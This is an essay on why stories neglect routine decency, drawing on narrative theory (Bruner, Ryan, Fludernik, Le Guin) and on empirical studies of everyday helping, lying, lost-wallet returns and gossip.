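Bruner's wording makes it easy to confuse three kinds of breach, which may be something unexpected, something wrong, or a quarrel. In *The Reality of Fiction* he calls the upset in a story a disruption of "the valued customary", which combines what people usually do with what they think right. His word "Trouble" also suggests a quarrel.

The girl who put out her candles with water did something surprising without wronging anyone, whereas a colleague who has never bought a round of drinks surprises nobody when he does the slight wrong of failing to buy the next one. People can also come into conflict when each breaks the other's norm by keeping their own. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, which Bruner's students discussed, Antigone believes she has a duty to bury her brother. Her uncle Creon, the king, forbids it because he believes he has a duty to keep order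 in the city.

Bruner's requirement that a story breach an expectation does not by itself give tellers a reason to prefer bad conduct, because an unexpected kindness is also a breach. The plot of one of his own examples, Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Sharer*, begins with such a kindness. A young captain on his first command lets his crew sleep and keeps the night watch himself. When he goes to pull up a ladder left hanging over the side, he finds a man in the water clinging to it. Bruner treats the night watch as part of the ordinary opening that the stranger disrupts. In Conrad's text, however, the captain's offer astonishes his chief mate, and the captain blames himself for the forgotten ladder and wonders whether it is ever wise to interfere with a ship's routine, even out of kindness.

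Kindness of this sort also presupposes a norm, which may be bleak. Hyvärinen discusses an interview in which a divorced woman describes how she and her husband stopped talking early in their marriage. He would come home late and go upstairs to read. Hyvärinen imagines that silence becomes the local norm in such a home, and that the husband would breach that norm if he walked in one evening wanting to talk. Asking about his wife's day would be routine decency in other homes, but in this one it would be unusual enough for her to tell her sister about it. She may have believed all along that husbands ought to talk to their wives, even though she did not expect hers to.

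A reader who infers norms from breaches will conclude from a story of betrayal that people generally rely on each other, and from a story about a stranger's astonishing generosity that strangers are not usually generous. Read this way, the unpleasant story is more reassuring about everyday life, although that impression may reflect only the teller's expectations.

Polanyi (1981), in *The Nature of Meaning of Stories in Conversation*, agrees that tellers present events as deviations from a script, but doubts that novelty explains much about what people tell. They often talk about lost luggage or colliding supermarket trolleys, which are not very novel. Polanyi thinks relevance matters more, since listeners care most about what is close to them. A story about a near miss can follow one about a stranger's fatal accident, because the listeners might have the same near miss themselves.

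She gives the example of a story about Uncle Bob comforting the teller, who was a frightened child at the time. It could follow another story about Bob's kindness, or one in which somebody claims he was nasty. It would seem out of place after a story about a fire in a wastepaper basket at a family reunion, even though Bob was there. Comforting a frightened child is about the least people expect of an uncle, but the teller can make it the point of a story because the family is discussing what sort of man Bob is.

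A skilled writer can also place the breach in how a story is told rather than in its events. Bruner cites the linguist Roman Jakobson, who defined the artist's task as making the ordinary strange, and mentions James Joyce, who found revelations in banal moments. A novelist could treat a returned umbrella the same way, though making it interesting takes more skill than making a murder interesting.

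### What might have happened

Marie-Laure Ryan gives a different explanation of why events interest people. As Baroni explains, she treats a plot as a network of what happens and what the characters plan, hope and fear. A character's success is worth telling because the character could have failed. Some events make better stories because they, in her phrase, "project a wider variety of forking paths". In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Baroni argues that theorists can now hardly discuss plot or tellability without these unrealised storylines, which formalist and structuralist theories largely neglected.

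The two theories differ over decent acts that follow the norm. For example, in a town where everyone hands in lost wallets, a man who is behind with his rent might find one full of cash, walk round the block twice, and take it to the police station. He has done what the town's script prescribes, so on a strict reading of Bruner there is nothing to tell. On Ryan's account there is a story, because while he hesitated he might have kept the money. Bruner could reply that an honest man is not supposed to hesitate, so the hesitation is the breach. But then any inner struggle would count as a breach, and Bruner's theory would explain less.

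Ryan's explanation seems to fit the wallet example better. It still depends partly on scripts, since listeners have to believe that the man might keep the money, and they judge this by what they know of people. It also implies that most routine decency goes untold, though for a slightly different reason from Bruner's. Passing the salt is expected, but it also has no interesting alternative. Both theories are consistent with Labov's view that little is at stake in such an act.

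Outcomes that never happen may also affect what a reader learns from stories that end well. A novelist who wants the return of a wallet to be gripping will spend pages on the finder's debts and his excuses for keeping the cash. A reader who counted only what the characters did would record one honest act, but a reader whose impression came from everything they considered and feared would have an impression mostly of theft.

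Hyvärinen gives a real example from Sonja Miettinen's interviews with bereaved daughters. A woman called Silja went to the hospital to see her father, who had died. She says that being left in peace there was one of the most important things in her grief. She then lists the people who did not come in, among them a priest, a doctor and somebody from the funeral parlour, and begins to cry as she describes saying goodbye. Hyvärinen points out that without the imagined interruptions this would be a rather sparse account of a visit.

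The hospital staff had shown Silja a small consideration by staying out of a room. She made this into a story by contrasting it with the interruptions she had dreaded, and Hyvärinen notes that the contrast works whether or not they are common. A reader who took her fears for the norm would conclude that Finnish hospitals seldom leave the bereaved alone, but the staff may have done the same for every family that week.

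## Stories that do without conflict

Nobody quarrels or does anything wrong in Silja's account of saying goodbye to her father. Handbooks for writers often say that a story needs conflict, meaning a clash between people or between a person and some obstacle. Critics of this rule have collected many counterexamples, which differ in what they leave out. Some have no conflict but still surprise the listener, some have neither conflict nor surprise, and some describe ordinary events in a surprising way. A story without a quarrel may still depend on a death, and only a story that needs no surprise could be about a man returning a ladder on the day he promised.

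### Talk about the day

Elinor Ochs and Lisa Capps's 2001 book on everyday storytelling, as Baroni summarises it, places conversational stories between two poles. At one, a single teller describes something like a brush with death to a quiet audience. The point is clear, and the story would work just as well in another setting. At the other, several people piece together a mildly interesting account while doing something else, and may finish without agreeing on what to think of it. For example, partners pressed about their day often report it reluctantly and don't try to make it sound important.

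Someone who is asked about their day has already been given the floor, so they don't need a reportable event to claim it. *How was your day?*, a study of this routine between parents and children, uses the term "today narrative" for an episode that begins when a parent asks what the child did at school. Some families rely on this routine more than others. Blum-Kulka (1993) compared dinner-table talk in eight Jewish-American and eight Israeli families and found that the American families made a ritual of recounting "today".

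Many of these reports have neither conflict nor surprise, so they are a promising place to look for routine decency. Ruth's husband asked her too, though, and she chose to tell him about the queue-jumper. An invitation to speak removes the risk of losing the floor, but the teller can still pick the oddest two minutes of the day.

In *Small Stories, Interaction and Identities*, Georgakopoulou (2007) uses the term "small stories" for several kinds of talk that researchers had neglected, and argues that they are common in everyday life. According to Colipca's (2008) review, the book draws on the talk of three 17-year-old girls in a small Greek town and 600 emails among six friends aged 28 to 35. Georgakopoulou found four types of small story in this material: promises to tell a story later, breaking news, plans for future events, and allusions to stories the participants all know.

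The girls' plans lack both conflict and surprise, since people arranging an evening want it to go as arranged. Plans also depend on routine decency, because three girls who agree to meet in town rely on each other to turn up. If they all do, nobody tells a story about it afterwards. The girls' breaking news was more selective and was usually about seeing a man.

A habitual narrative, such as the divorced woman's account of her silent marriage, tells once what happened many times. Hyvärinen notes that such passages seldom contain one clear moment when things go wrong. Her account still contains a grievance, because she describes a lasting state of affairs for the listener to judge.

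The habitual form suits routine decency better than any other. At a funeral, someone might say, "He rang his mother every Sunday for thirty years." That sentence covers more than 1,500 phone calls in nine words and, unlike a story about one call, shows how often he rang.

Sometimes the listeners already know the story. Norrick (2009) argues in *Twice-told tales* that retelling familiar stories brings a group together, confirms who belongs to it and conveys its values. He adds elsewhere that in humour, the pleasure of telling the story together and laughing makes up for the lack of news. But the event usually surprised somebody once, and events that nobody thought worth telling the first time don't become familiar stories. A family may tell every year how the dog got the Christmas turkey, but not how the turkey reached the table on many other Christmases.

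### Experience instead of plot

In *Towards a 'Natural' Narratology* (1996), the literary theorist Monika Fludernik drew on research into oral storytelling to redefine narrative as text that evokes what it is like to live through something, a quality she calls experientiality. In her view, a narrative needs somebody, human or humanlike, who has the experience, but it doesn't need a plot. Bruner, by contrast, thought that a sequence of events was perhaps the main property of narrative.

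Being passed the salt could make a story under Fludernik's definition. Suppose a widower has eaten alone for months. At a friend's table, a woman hands him the salt before he asks, as his wife used to. Nobody opposes him and nothing remarkable happens, but few listeners would ask "So what?"

Fludernik still has to explain why people tell some experiences and not others. In a later essay that Baroni quotes, she says events become tellable once they "have started to mean something to the narrator on an emotional level". People retell what was memorable, funny, scary or exciting. Hyvärinen argues that whether an experience is memorable or funny depends on what the person expected. The widower, for example, notices the salt because he had stopped expecting anyone to pass it.

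Hyvärinen also discusses the novelist Julian Barnes, whose wife, Pat Kavanagh, died in 2008, 37 days after doctors diagnosed a brain tumour. In *Levels of Life* (2013), Barnes recalls the last book she read, the last wine she drank and the last clothes she bought. The list has no plot or opponent, but he chose these ordinary things because her death made them the last. For a time he could remember almost nothing from before the diagnosis, although they had been married since 1979.

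### Novels about nothing

Marie-Laure Ryan refers to Gustave Flaubert when she remarks that high literature often makes art out of the not-tellable. Kukkonen's *Problems of Tellability in German Eighteenth-Century Criticism and Novel-Writing* repeats her point that he called *Madame Bovary* a "novel about nothing". Flaubert cannot have meant that it was free of trouble, since Emma Bovary has two affairs, ruins her husband with debts and swallows arsenic.

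Kukkonen's own example is about eighty years older. In 1774 the Austrian writer Maria Anna Sagar published a novel whose title translates as *Karoline's Diary, without extraordinary events, or just about none at all*. In the preface she suggests that a woman from provincial Bohemia may have nothing interesting to say, or that perhaps she wants readers to wonder how she will fill three hundred pages with nothing.

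Karoline, who is about to marry, writes letters to her sister Nanette. She begins with a dull dinner party, and Nanette, who was there, tells her that her scribbling isn't worth anyone's attention. Karoline therefore starts copying out the history of her friend Eleonora, which includes an abduction, a predatory duke and a duchess who finds her lost son, and Nanette doesn't interrupt again.

Later Karoline plans a ridiculous romance with rescued princesses, decades of searching, bloody wars and a wedding that lasts for years. Kukkonen concludes that a novel can have too many remarkable events as well as too few, because readers also need some connection with life as they know it. Karoline's writing master, Herr Cyrili, also asks how she will cover all the expenses she has imposed on her characters in Eleonora's story, including debts and army commissions. She offers to kill off some of the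 older characters for their money and to hide a treasure in the library. Paying one's debts is routine decency, and it comes up here because the plot has left nobody able to do it.

In Kukkonen's view, the focus of novels was shifting in this period from extraordinary events to how characters respond to them. Friedrich von Blanckenburg, in an essay on the novel also published in 1774, argued that even the smallest event has a series of causes, many of them tiny. A writer who traced them would need more room for one event than ordinary novels used for ten. A novelist who followed this advice would have reason to include many small acts of decency.

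Sagar gives Karoline's courtship some of this attention, but she also keeps reminding readers how conventional it is. She writes the scene in which Karoline accepts her fiancé as dialogue in a play. Kukkonen thinks that this reverses Bruner's principle, because Sagar makes the story worth telling by displaying the canonical pattern instead of breaking it. Meir Sternberg's theory, which Abbott (2011) describes in *Narrativity*, can account for such cases. It explains suspense, curiosity and surprise by how the order in which things happen interacts with the order in which a teller discloses them, so a writer can surprise readers with events that would have surprised nobody who was there.

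Slice-of-life fiction follows a stretch of everyday life without building to a climax. In Kiyohiko Azuma's manga *Yotsuba&!*, a small girl moves to a new town with her father, and much of a chapter may concern her first encounter with a swing or an air conditioner. The neighbours feed her, play with her and answer her questions. Air conditioners astonish Yotsuba, though they are familiar to adult readers. Because she doesn't know the scripts, other people have to explain them aloud, so the dialogue can include ordinary conduct that most fiction leaves unstated.

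### The carrier bag and the four-part form

In her essay *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), Ursula K. Le Guin attacked the idea that stories are about conflict. She contrasts mammoth hunters with a woman gathering wild oats, who has a baby in a sling and a small child carrying the basket. She traces the hunters' kind of story through Cain and Abel to the bombing of Nagasaki. Le Guin argues that early people needed something to carry food home in before they needed weapons, and that a novel is also a kind of container, which holds people and things in relation to each other.

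Le Guin leaves room for conflict in stories. In a passage quoted in Ploughshares' *A Carrier Bag Theory of Revolution*, she accepts that struggle may be a necessary element of a whole which "itself cannot be characterized either as conflict or as harmony". She also admits that it is hard to make a tale of husking oats one seed at a time as gripping as one about hunting a mammoth. Her essay argues for what fiction could include, but she concedes a good deal to Labov about what holds an audience.

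Writers looking for an established tradition without conflict often mention kishōtenketsu, a four-part form used in East Asia. A passage on the blog Languagehat, which draws on the writer Matthew Salesses, contrasts it with a Western model centred on conflict. *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing* (Oh, 2025) traces the form to Chinese poetry and gives its parts as introduction, development, twist or climax, and conclusion. Because people also use the form to organise music and arguments, it cannot determine whether the characters in a story fight, and a murder mystery could follow it too.

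Japanese teachers often explain kishōtenketsu, a four-part form, with a short verse. The first line introduces the daughters of a thread merchant, and the second gives their ages. The third turns to warlords, who kill with bows and arrows. The fourth says that the merchant's daughters kill with their eyes. Nobody in the verse is in conflict with anybody, and the surprise comes from the order of the lines. Kishōtenketsu shows that a traditional story can do without conflict, but the form requires a turn. A neighbour returning an umbrella would fit easily into the first two parts, but the third would still have to bring something unexpected.

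### The kindnesses in Ellen Laidlaw's story

The Scottish story that Labov analyses in *Ordinary events*, about the death of Ellen Laidlaw's father, is only 26 lines long. It has no opponent or quarrel, but it has a good deal of kindness. The old man's wife settles him in the garden, hurries her shopping for his sake and makes him a coffee. The conductress remembers where the wife said she was going, and jokes that she's glad not to be waiting for the shopping.

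Labov reduces the story to a chain of causes. Four of the six links before the old man falls off the settee are small acts of care by his wife, ending with her shaking him to ask if he wants the coffee. Her kindness is part of the plot, because it leads her to discover that he is dead.

Labov mentions in introducing the story that Laidlaw's mother had been looking after her husband throughout his final illness. This care was the largest kindness, but Laidlaw describes only the afternoon her husband died.

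Defenders of the conflict rule can reply that no audience would have heard about these kindnesses without the death, and Labov's reading of the domestic details as a way of building suspense supports them. They might also argue that the story does contain a conflict, with illness as the opponent, but on that reading no story could count against the rule. If a woman making coffee is in conflict with death, then anyone who wants anything is in conflict with whatever might prevent it.

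The narrower claim that a story needs an event of some consequence is easier to defend. Abbott reports that the narratologist Wolf Schmid rates events by their relevance, unpredictability, persistence, irreversibility and "non-iterativity", meaning that they do not keep happening. None of these criteria requires an opponent. The old man's death rates highly on most of them, though his illness made it more predictable. Making him a coffee rates low on nearly all of them, and non-iterativity rules out routine acts almost by definition. A theorist who no longer requires conflict can therefore still have good reason to leave out routine decency.

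### How much the exceptions change

Quiet fiction depends partly on eventful fiction. Sagar's title is funny because readers in 1774 expected novels to have extraordinary events. Hyvärinen similarly points out that deliberately boring stories break listeners' expectations of how people tell stories. If most novels were uneventful, a title promising an uneventful novel would not attract readers. A defender of Bruner could say that such works are breaches too, and that they can surprise readers only while they remain uncommon.

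This argument does not apply to small stories, plans and reluctant reports of the day, which people don't tell for effect. These are very common, and they are the best evidence that talk about events can do without both conflict and surprise. Hyvärinen is right to doubt whether a plan is a story, but the label matters little to a reader who wants to know how people behave. The greater difficulty is that most of this talk goes unrecorded. Georgakopoulou had to record the girls' conversations herself, and the emails she collected were private. Someone who reads only published stories will therefore find far more about abducted heiresses than about teenagers deciding where to meet.

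Quiet stories may matter more than their number suggests, because each can contain so many small decencies. Suppose, using invented figures, that one story in twenty is quiet and shows thirty small decencies, while each of the others shows three in passing. Someone who reads all twenty meets 87, more than a third of them in the quiet story. The average is still only a little over four per story, whereas Ruth met with about ten on a single Tuesday. Replacing the invented figures would require counting acts of help in fiction, and whoever counted them would have to decide whether a character drinking a cup of coffee is evidence that somebody kindly made it.

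## How often people help, tell the truth and return what they find

To judge whether fiction underrepresents small kindnesses, we need to know how common they are in real life. Researchers have measured a few kinds of routine decency by filming people at home, asking them how often they lie, and handing in supposedly lost wallets to see whether they were returned. Their results leave out much of Ruth's Tuesday, including the supplier who rang when he had promised to, but they are much better than guesswork.

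### Passing the knife

The most direct evidence on small favours comes from *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, by Giovanni Rossi and seven colleagues. They analysed about 41 hours of video in which 363 people cooked, ate, did housework or talked with relatives, friends and neighbours. The people spoke English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Siwu (in Ghana), Cha'palaa (in Ecuador) or Murrinhpatha (in northern Australia).

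The researchers looked for moments when one person showed a need that another could meet at once. Usually somebody asked for something, such as a knife, but people who were visibly struggling to reach a light switch also counted. The researchers found 1,100 of these moments, an average of one every 2.3 minutes. How often they occurred depended more on what people were doing than on their culture. Someone needed help every 1.7 minutes when people were busy with a task like cooking, and every 7.7 minutes when they were only talking. At the rate for shared tasks, members of a family that cooks together for an hour would need help about 35 times.

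People who ask for help usually get it. In the 950 cases that the researchers could sort into help, refusal or no response, people helped 752 times (79 per cent), refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. Relatives were no more helpful to each other than friends and neighbours were. Murrinhpatha speakers also rarely refused, but they ignored requests more often than average. Joe Blythe, who recorded them, speculates that ignoring requests helps them cope with persistent demands for goods and services.

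In most of the languages, most people who helped did so without a word, and helpers hardly ever explained why they were helping. Refusals were almost always spoken, in 73 of the 75 cases the researchers could classify. In 67 of all 90 refusals, or 74 per cent, people gave a reason, such as "I'm busy" or "There's too little left". Usually the reason was the whole refusal, and only 16 people said "no" or something equivalent.

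English and Italian speakers talked more than others as they helped. The researchers connect this with how these speakers ask for help. People can respond to "Bring me a knife" by just bringing it, but "Can you bring me a knife?" is a question, and they tend to answer it with "sure" before they get up.

Bruner thought that people need a story only when somebody departs from what is normal, and the same pattern appears in these recordings within seconds. Nobody asks why you passed the salt, but if you don't pass it, you will probably give a reason, which is a very short account of a departure from the norm. Help therefore begins to drop out of the verbal record before anyone tells a story about the meal. A transcript would include nearly every refusal and its excuse. But if it contained a request for a knife followed by nothing, a reader could not tell whether the other person had handed over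 the knife or ignored the request. In these recordings, people silently helped about seven times as often as they ignored a request.

People seldom thank each other for small favours, so thanks are a poor record of how often favours happen. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, looked for thanks in recordings of the same eight languages. They counted any sign of appreciation immediately after the help, including a nod, "good job" or "sweet". People gave one after 51 of 928 successful requests, or 5.5 per cent. English speakers did so most often, though only 18 times in 124. Speakers of Cha'palaa, which has no conventional way of saying thank you, never did in 96 cases.

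Floyd and colleagues argue that among people who share a household or a village, help is part of doing one's share, and the others repay it by doing theirs, so they do not conclude that people are ungrateful. Thanking someone for passing a dish might sound strange in Lao or Siwu. The researchers counted only thanks given on the spot and excluded formal settings, where people may well be more polite.

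Both sets of figures come from people who knew each other, were usually in the same room, and were asking for very little. Rossi and colleagues chose recordings with clear sound and pictures, left out cases involving children, and took no more than fifteen cases from any one gathering. In an early test of their method, eight researchers classifying the same English responses agreed only about two-thirds of the time, so the team narrowed the definitions and reclassified the responses. The definitions also affect the rate. Floyd and colleagues excluded ignored requests and found that people met 88 per cent of the rest. Under either definition, people who know each other help far more often than they refuse, but the rates are not precise to two decimal places.

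### Children, and help that nobody asks for

In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested 336 children aged four to nine in Germany, Namibia, Bolivia, Argentina and two communities in Kenya. Each child watched another of the same age and sex play a game that involved steering marbles round a small course. The researchers had arranged for marbles to fall through a hidden cut in a cup or paper bag, and for the player to be faced with a box that would not open. Only the watching child had learned beforehand how to open it.

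Most children helped with the box, from an estimated 75 per cent among Kikuyu children in Kenya to 88 per cent among Quechua children in Bolivia. The same two groups were lowest and highest for the spilled marbles, at 45 and 76 per cent. In every community, nine-year-olds helped with the marbles less than four-year-olds did, by 20 to 27 percentage points, while help with the box hardly changed with age. The player could easily pick up marbles alone, so the older children seem to have become better at judging when somebody needed them. If so, their lower rate of helping with the marbles is a poor measure of their kindness.

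German children were unusual in often explaining how the box worked while they opened it. Zeidler and colleagues note that German parents tend to teach in the same way. The game was designed to feel natural everywhere, but the researchers had planned the accidents, and helpers only had to get up and walk a few metres. The researchers would like to see the game supplemented with observations of children's everyday helping.

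The children could see that the player was stuck, but Ruth didn't know she had dropped a glove until the boy ran after her. Aime, Broesch and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*, call this proactive helping, and one of their examples is chasing after a customer who has left a jacket in a coffee shop. It is harder for the helper, who has to notice a problem that the other person has missed.

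Researchers tested whether children help without being asked, working with nineteen children in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. An adult dropped something without seeming to notice, and the children were more likely to help if she had earlier made it clear that she wanted the object. In an earlier study in North America, Felix Warneken found that a third of children aged 22 months picked up the object at least once, as did three-quarters of those aged 28 months. Nineteen children are too few to give a rate, but their behaviour suggests that unasked help is not limited to North American toddlers. Rossi and colleagues left this kind of help out of their count from the kitchen recordings, which covered only cases in which someone showed a need. A count that included people who notice an empty glass and fill it would be higher.

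### Who tells the lies

Since a camera cannot show who is lying, researchers mostly ask people how often they lie. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The question appeared in an online survey among unrelated ones about household products. They defined a lie as any deliberate attempt to mislead, however small or well meant.

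In a diary study published in 1996, Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that people told one or two lies a day, and other researchers went on to quote that figure as though it described the typical person. A later survey found a similar average, 1.65 lies a day, but 59.9 per cent of respondents reported telling none. Half of all the lies came from 5.3 per cent of respondents, and the top 1 per cent told more than a fifth. Someone who knew people only through their lies would keep encountering this small group.

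A single day may not show how often someone usually lies, so Serota and Levine later worked with Tony Docan-Morgan to follow 632 people, who reported 116,366 lies over 91 days. About three-quarters of the participants consistently lied little, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Levine is a professor. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes accounted for the rest.

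Lies made up 7 per cent of the participants' communication, and almost nine in ten were little white lies. The 7 per cent figure is the closest available to a base rate for lying, though it depends on what counts as one communication. It also overstates how often people behave badly, because some white lies, such as a guest's praise for a dry cake, are a form of routine decency.

Researchers have found the same lopsided pattern in several other countries, including Britain, where Serota and Levine (2014) repeated the survey. *A few prolific liars in Japan* (Daiku, Serota and Levine, 2021) found it among 305 Japanese students, although these students lied more than the American adults. Only 37.4 per cent had told no lies in the past day, and most of that group said they had last lied within the week. Of all the students, 96.4 per cent had lied within the month. About half the students had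 little confidence in the numbers they gave, and the researchers excluded one participant who reported more than 10,000 lies in a day.

Recent research gives similar results. Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra (2026), in *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions*, cite a 2024 set of seven studies from five continents that found the same distribution, and a 2026 study in which college students told an average of 1.5 lies a day. They also asked thirty Romanians, 27 of them women, to keep a diary of their conversations for two weeks. The diaries supplied 1,305 pieces of information, of which 867 came from entirely truthful exchanges and 32 from entirely deceptive ones. The other 406 came from exchanges that mixed truth and deception, and 191 of these were lies.

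The diary form asked people to describe a truthful piece of information from each conversation and then, if there was one, a deceptive piece. Half an hour of honest talk with a single fib could therefore be recorded as one truth and one lie, so the result does not mean that about one statement in six was false. The diaries are better evidence of how people lie than of how often. People mostly lie in conversations in which they also tell the truth.

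Participants in all these studies may have lied about how often they lie. Serota and Levine respond by citing a study by other researchers in which people's reports of their own lies agreed with measures of their behavior. But the agreement can be weak. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, a 2025 study, participants reported an average of 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day. Those who admitted to more big lies also cheated more on an anagram task, but the correlation was only about 0.15. Self-reports therefore give some information about lying, but they aren't reliable counts.

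### Wallets handed in at the counter

The best-known test of honesty with lost property, *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), measured what people did instead of relying on self-reports. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They took each one to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar place, said they had found it in the street, asked the person there to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held money worth $13.45, adjusted for local prices. The researchers then waited up to 100 days for an email.

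Staff wrote to the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. In those three countries, the rates were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Neither members of the public nor academic economists had predicted this rise.

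Cohn and colleagues found that security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference to the pattern. The researchers also collected some of the wallets and found more than 98 per cent of the money still there, so staff were not keeping the cash and returning the rest. The researchers attribute the results partly to concern for the owner. In the same three countries, staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to email about a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is worthless to anyone but the owner. The researchers also think people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

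These rates are well below the 79 per cent for requests at home, but the situations were very different. The wallet's owner was an absent stranger, and helping meant stopping work to write an email rather than reaching across a table. A receptionist who put the wallet in a drawer and forgot about it would count the same as one who took the cash. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, points out that the person at the counter had just watched somebody hand in a wallet he could have kept, and his example may have encouraged them to be honest. Nobody in the experiment found a wallet alone on a pavement, so the results are weak evidence of what a finder would do.

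Rates also varied widely between countries, from 14 to 76 per cent. Switzerland and Norway were near the top, and China and Morocco were at the bottom. Jonathan Schulz, an economist who was not involved in the experiment, told The New Daily (2019) that some of the countries with low rates have a strong morality of loyalty to one's own group. People there might even think it wrong to return the wallet instead of giving the money to their family. This may explain some of the difference, but rates also varied greatly for wallets with no money to give to a family. Differences in how readily staff email strangers could also matter.

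When a lost wallet belongs to a stranger and returning it takes a few minutes, it is quite ordinary for people not to bother. A novel in which every lost wallet came back would make people seem more helpful than they are.

### Cheating and standing by

Laboratory experiments can make people look much worse. *Lying about money and game points by men and women* cites work by Lundquist and colleagues in which roughly 40 to 80 per cent of participants lied when lying could earn them money. Other tasks produce far less dishonesty. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, 751 people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the researchers classed the 74 (9.9 per cent) who claimed more than thirteen as liars. This method would miss someone who had solved five and claimed nine.

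These figures differ from the surveys partly because they measure different things. An experimenter studying lying has to give people a reason to lie, and usually makes sure the lie goes unpunished. People have no such reason for most of what they say in a day. Ruth's colleague had a small motive to lie about the invoice, but a person who says that it is raining, or that the meeting is at three, has none. Serota and colleagues mention research in which people considered lying only when the truth would cause them a problem. How often people lie therefore depends on how often they are tempted as well as how often they give in, so people could be truthful nearly all day and still cheat half the time when they are paid to.

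In experiments that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, participants who heard a stranger apparently having a seizure were less likely to report it if they thought others could hear it too. Such an emergency is frightening and unfamiliar, and people have no practiced way to respond. Failing to act in one is serious, but it is weak evidence about whether the same people would help in everyday ways, such as passing the salt.

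Closeness does not always make people more honest. Scientific American reports that participants in a study by DePaulo and Deborah Kashy lied to their spouses and children less than once in every ten conversations. But when people described serious lies, such as those about affairs or injuries, 53 per cent of the lies told by members of the public were to people close to them, as were 72.7 per cent of those told by students. A stranger has little reason to care whether you are having an affair. The most serious lies, which also make the best stories, tend to happen in the same households where people routinely help each other with small things.

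### Places and periods without figures

Most of these studies were done in conditions that were convenient for the researchers. The wallet experiment mainly covered the largest cities in each country. Much of the evidence on lying comes from students, and the American survey underrepresented Hispanic people. Rossi and colleagues included four small or rural communities outside the industrialised world, but they filmed only ten to sixteen gatherings in each language.

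The figures are also all recent. The oldest, from DePaulo's diaries, date from the 1990s, whereas much of what a reader learns about people from novels comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when nobody made such measurements. Helping rates differ little between speakers of eight very different languages, which gives some reason to think that people in Sagar's Bohemia passed each other the bread about as readily as people do now. The wallet results don't support a similar conclusion about how they treated strangers, since the rates vary more than fivefold between countries today.

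## Which acts are talked about, retold and put into fiction

Most acts of routine decency take seconds, and the two people involved may forget them by evening. For such an act to reach a novel, someone has to notice and mention it, a listener has to pass it on, and a writer has to think it worth a scene. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but never with the same acts, so nobody can trace a single act, such as returning a dropped glove, through all of them. The separate results still show roughly at which steps such acts are lost.

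### Good deeds at first hand, bad ones by hearsay

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, or answered "none of the above". Of 13,240 reports, 15.3 per cent described a moral event and 13.6 per cent an immoral one.

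The two totals are close because they combine acts that participants did or received with acts they only learned about, from conversation or through channels such as social media. Participants did or received moral acts more often than immoral ones, but when they only learned about an act, it was more than twice as likely to be immoral.

Participants also reported being treated well more often than badly, which a tendency to exaggerate their own good deeds would not explain. Part of the difference between what people experience and what they hear about probably comes from audience size. A favour usually has one recipient, but thousands of people read about a theft that reaches the news, and each of them can report having learned about an immoral act. The company people keep may matter too. Religious participants did immoral things about as often as the others but heard about them less often,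 and Hofmann and colleagues suggest that they may have been selective about what they listened to.

Little of what the participants reported can have been routine decency. In 71 per cent of their reports they mentioned nothing moral or immoral. Yet people filmed at home with family and friends needed some small help every couple of minutes, so many of the hours those reports covered must have included somebody passing a plate or answering a question. If Ruth's phone had buzzed just after lunch on her Tuesday, she would probably have chosen "none of the above", although somebody had just passed her the salt. Participants could report an act only if they thought of it as moral, which excluded most small kindnesses.

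Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, make the opposite criticism of this method, that people who answer repeated questions about morality start to look for it and so may report too much. They instead had 542 Americans carry the Electronically Activated Recorder, which switches itself on for short periods throughout the day. Trained assistants read 50,961 transcribed snippets and judged 4.7 per cent of them to have moral content, even though they counted remarks as slight as "I love you too sweet pea". Other participants had guessed that about 21.5 per cent of their conversation touched on morality. A program the researchers trained found moral content in 2.2 per cent of nearly 112,000 private Facebook posts.

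These figures don't contradict Hofmann's, because he asked about acts and Atari recorded talk. People may do right and wrong far more often than they discuss it. Atari and colleagues accept that the two methods may measure different aspects of moral life. In discussing cultures with stricter norms, they mention the possibility that people who expect good behaviour talk only about violations and good acts that require unusual sacrifice. This can't be tested with their American recordings, and their participants were not typical. Some were breast cancer patients and their partners, and others had recently separated from a husband or wife, which might have led them to talk about wrongdoing more than usual.

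### Talk about people who are absent

Ruth's story about the queue-jumper was gossip in the academic sense, which covers any talk about someone who isn't there, kind or unkind. *UC Riverside study busts myths about gossip* (Warren, 2019) reports that the psychologist Megan Robbins and her student Alexander Karan used the same kind of recorder with 467 people and identified 4,003 instances of gossip. About three-quarters were neutral. Of the rest, 604 were negative and 376 positive. Warren describes negative gossip as twice as common as positive, but the counts give a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

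Positive and negative talk were more evenly balanced in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021). For ten days, 309 people in the Netherlands answered four text messages a day, describing 5,284 occasions on which they had told or heard something about an absent person. They rated 35.9 per cent of this talk as negative, 32.6 per cent as positive and 31.5 per cent as neutral. Only 14.8 per cent concerned somebody who had broken a social norm or rule.

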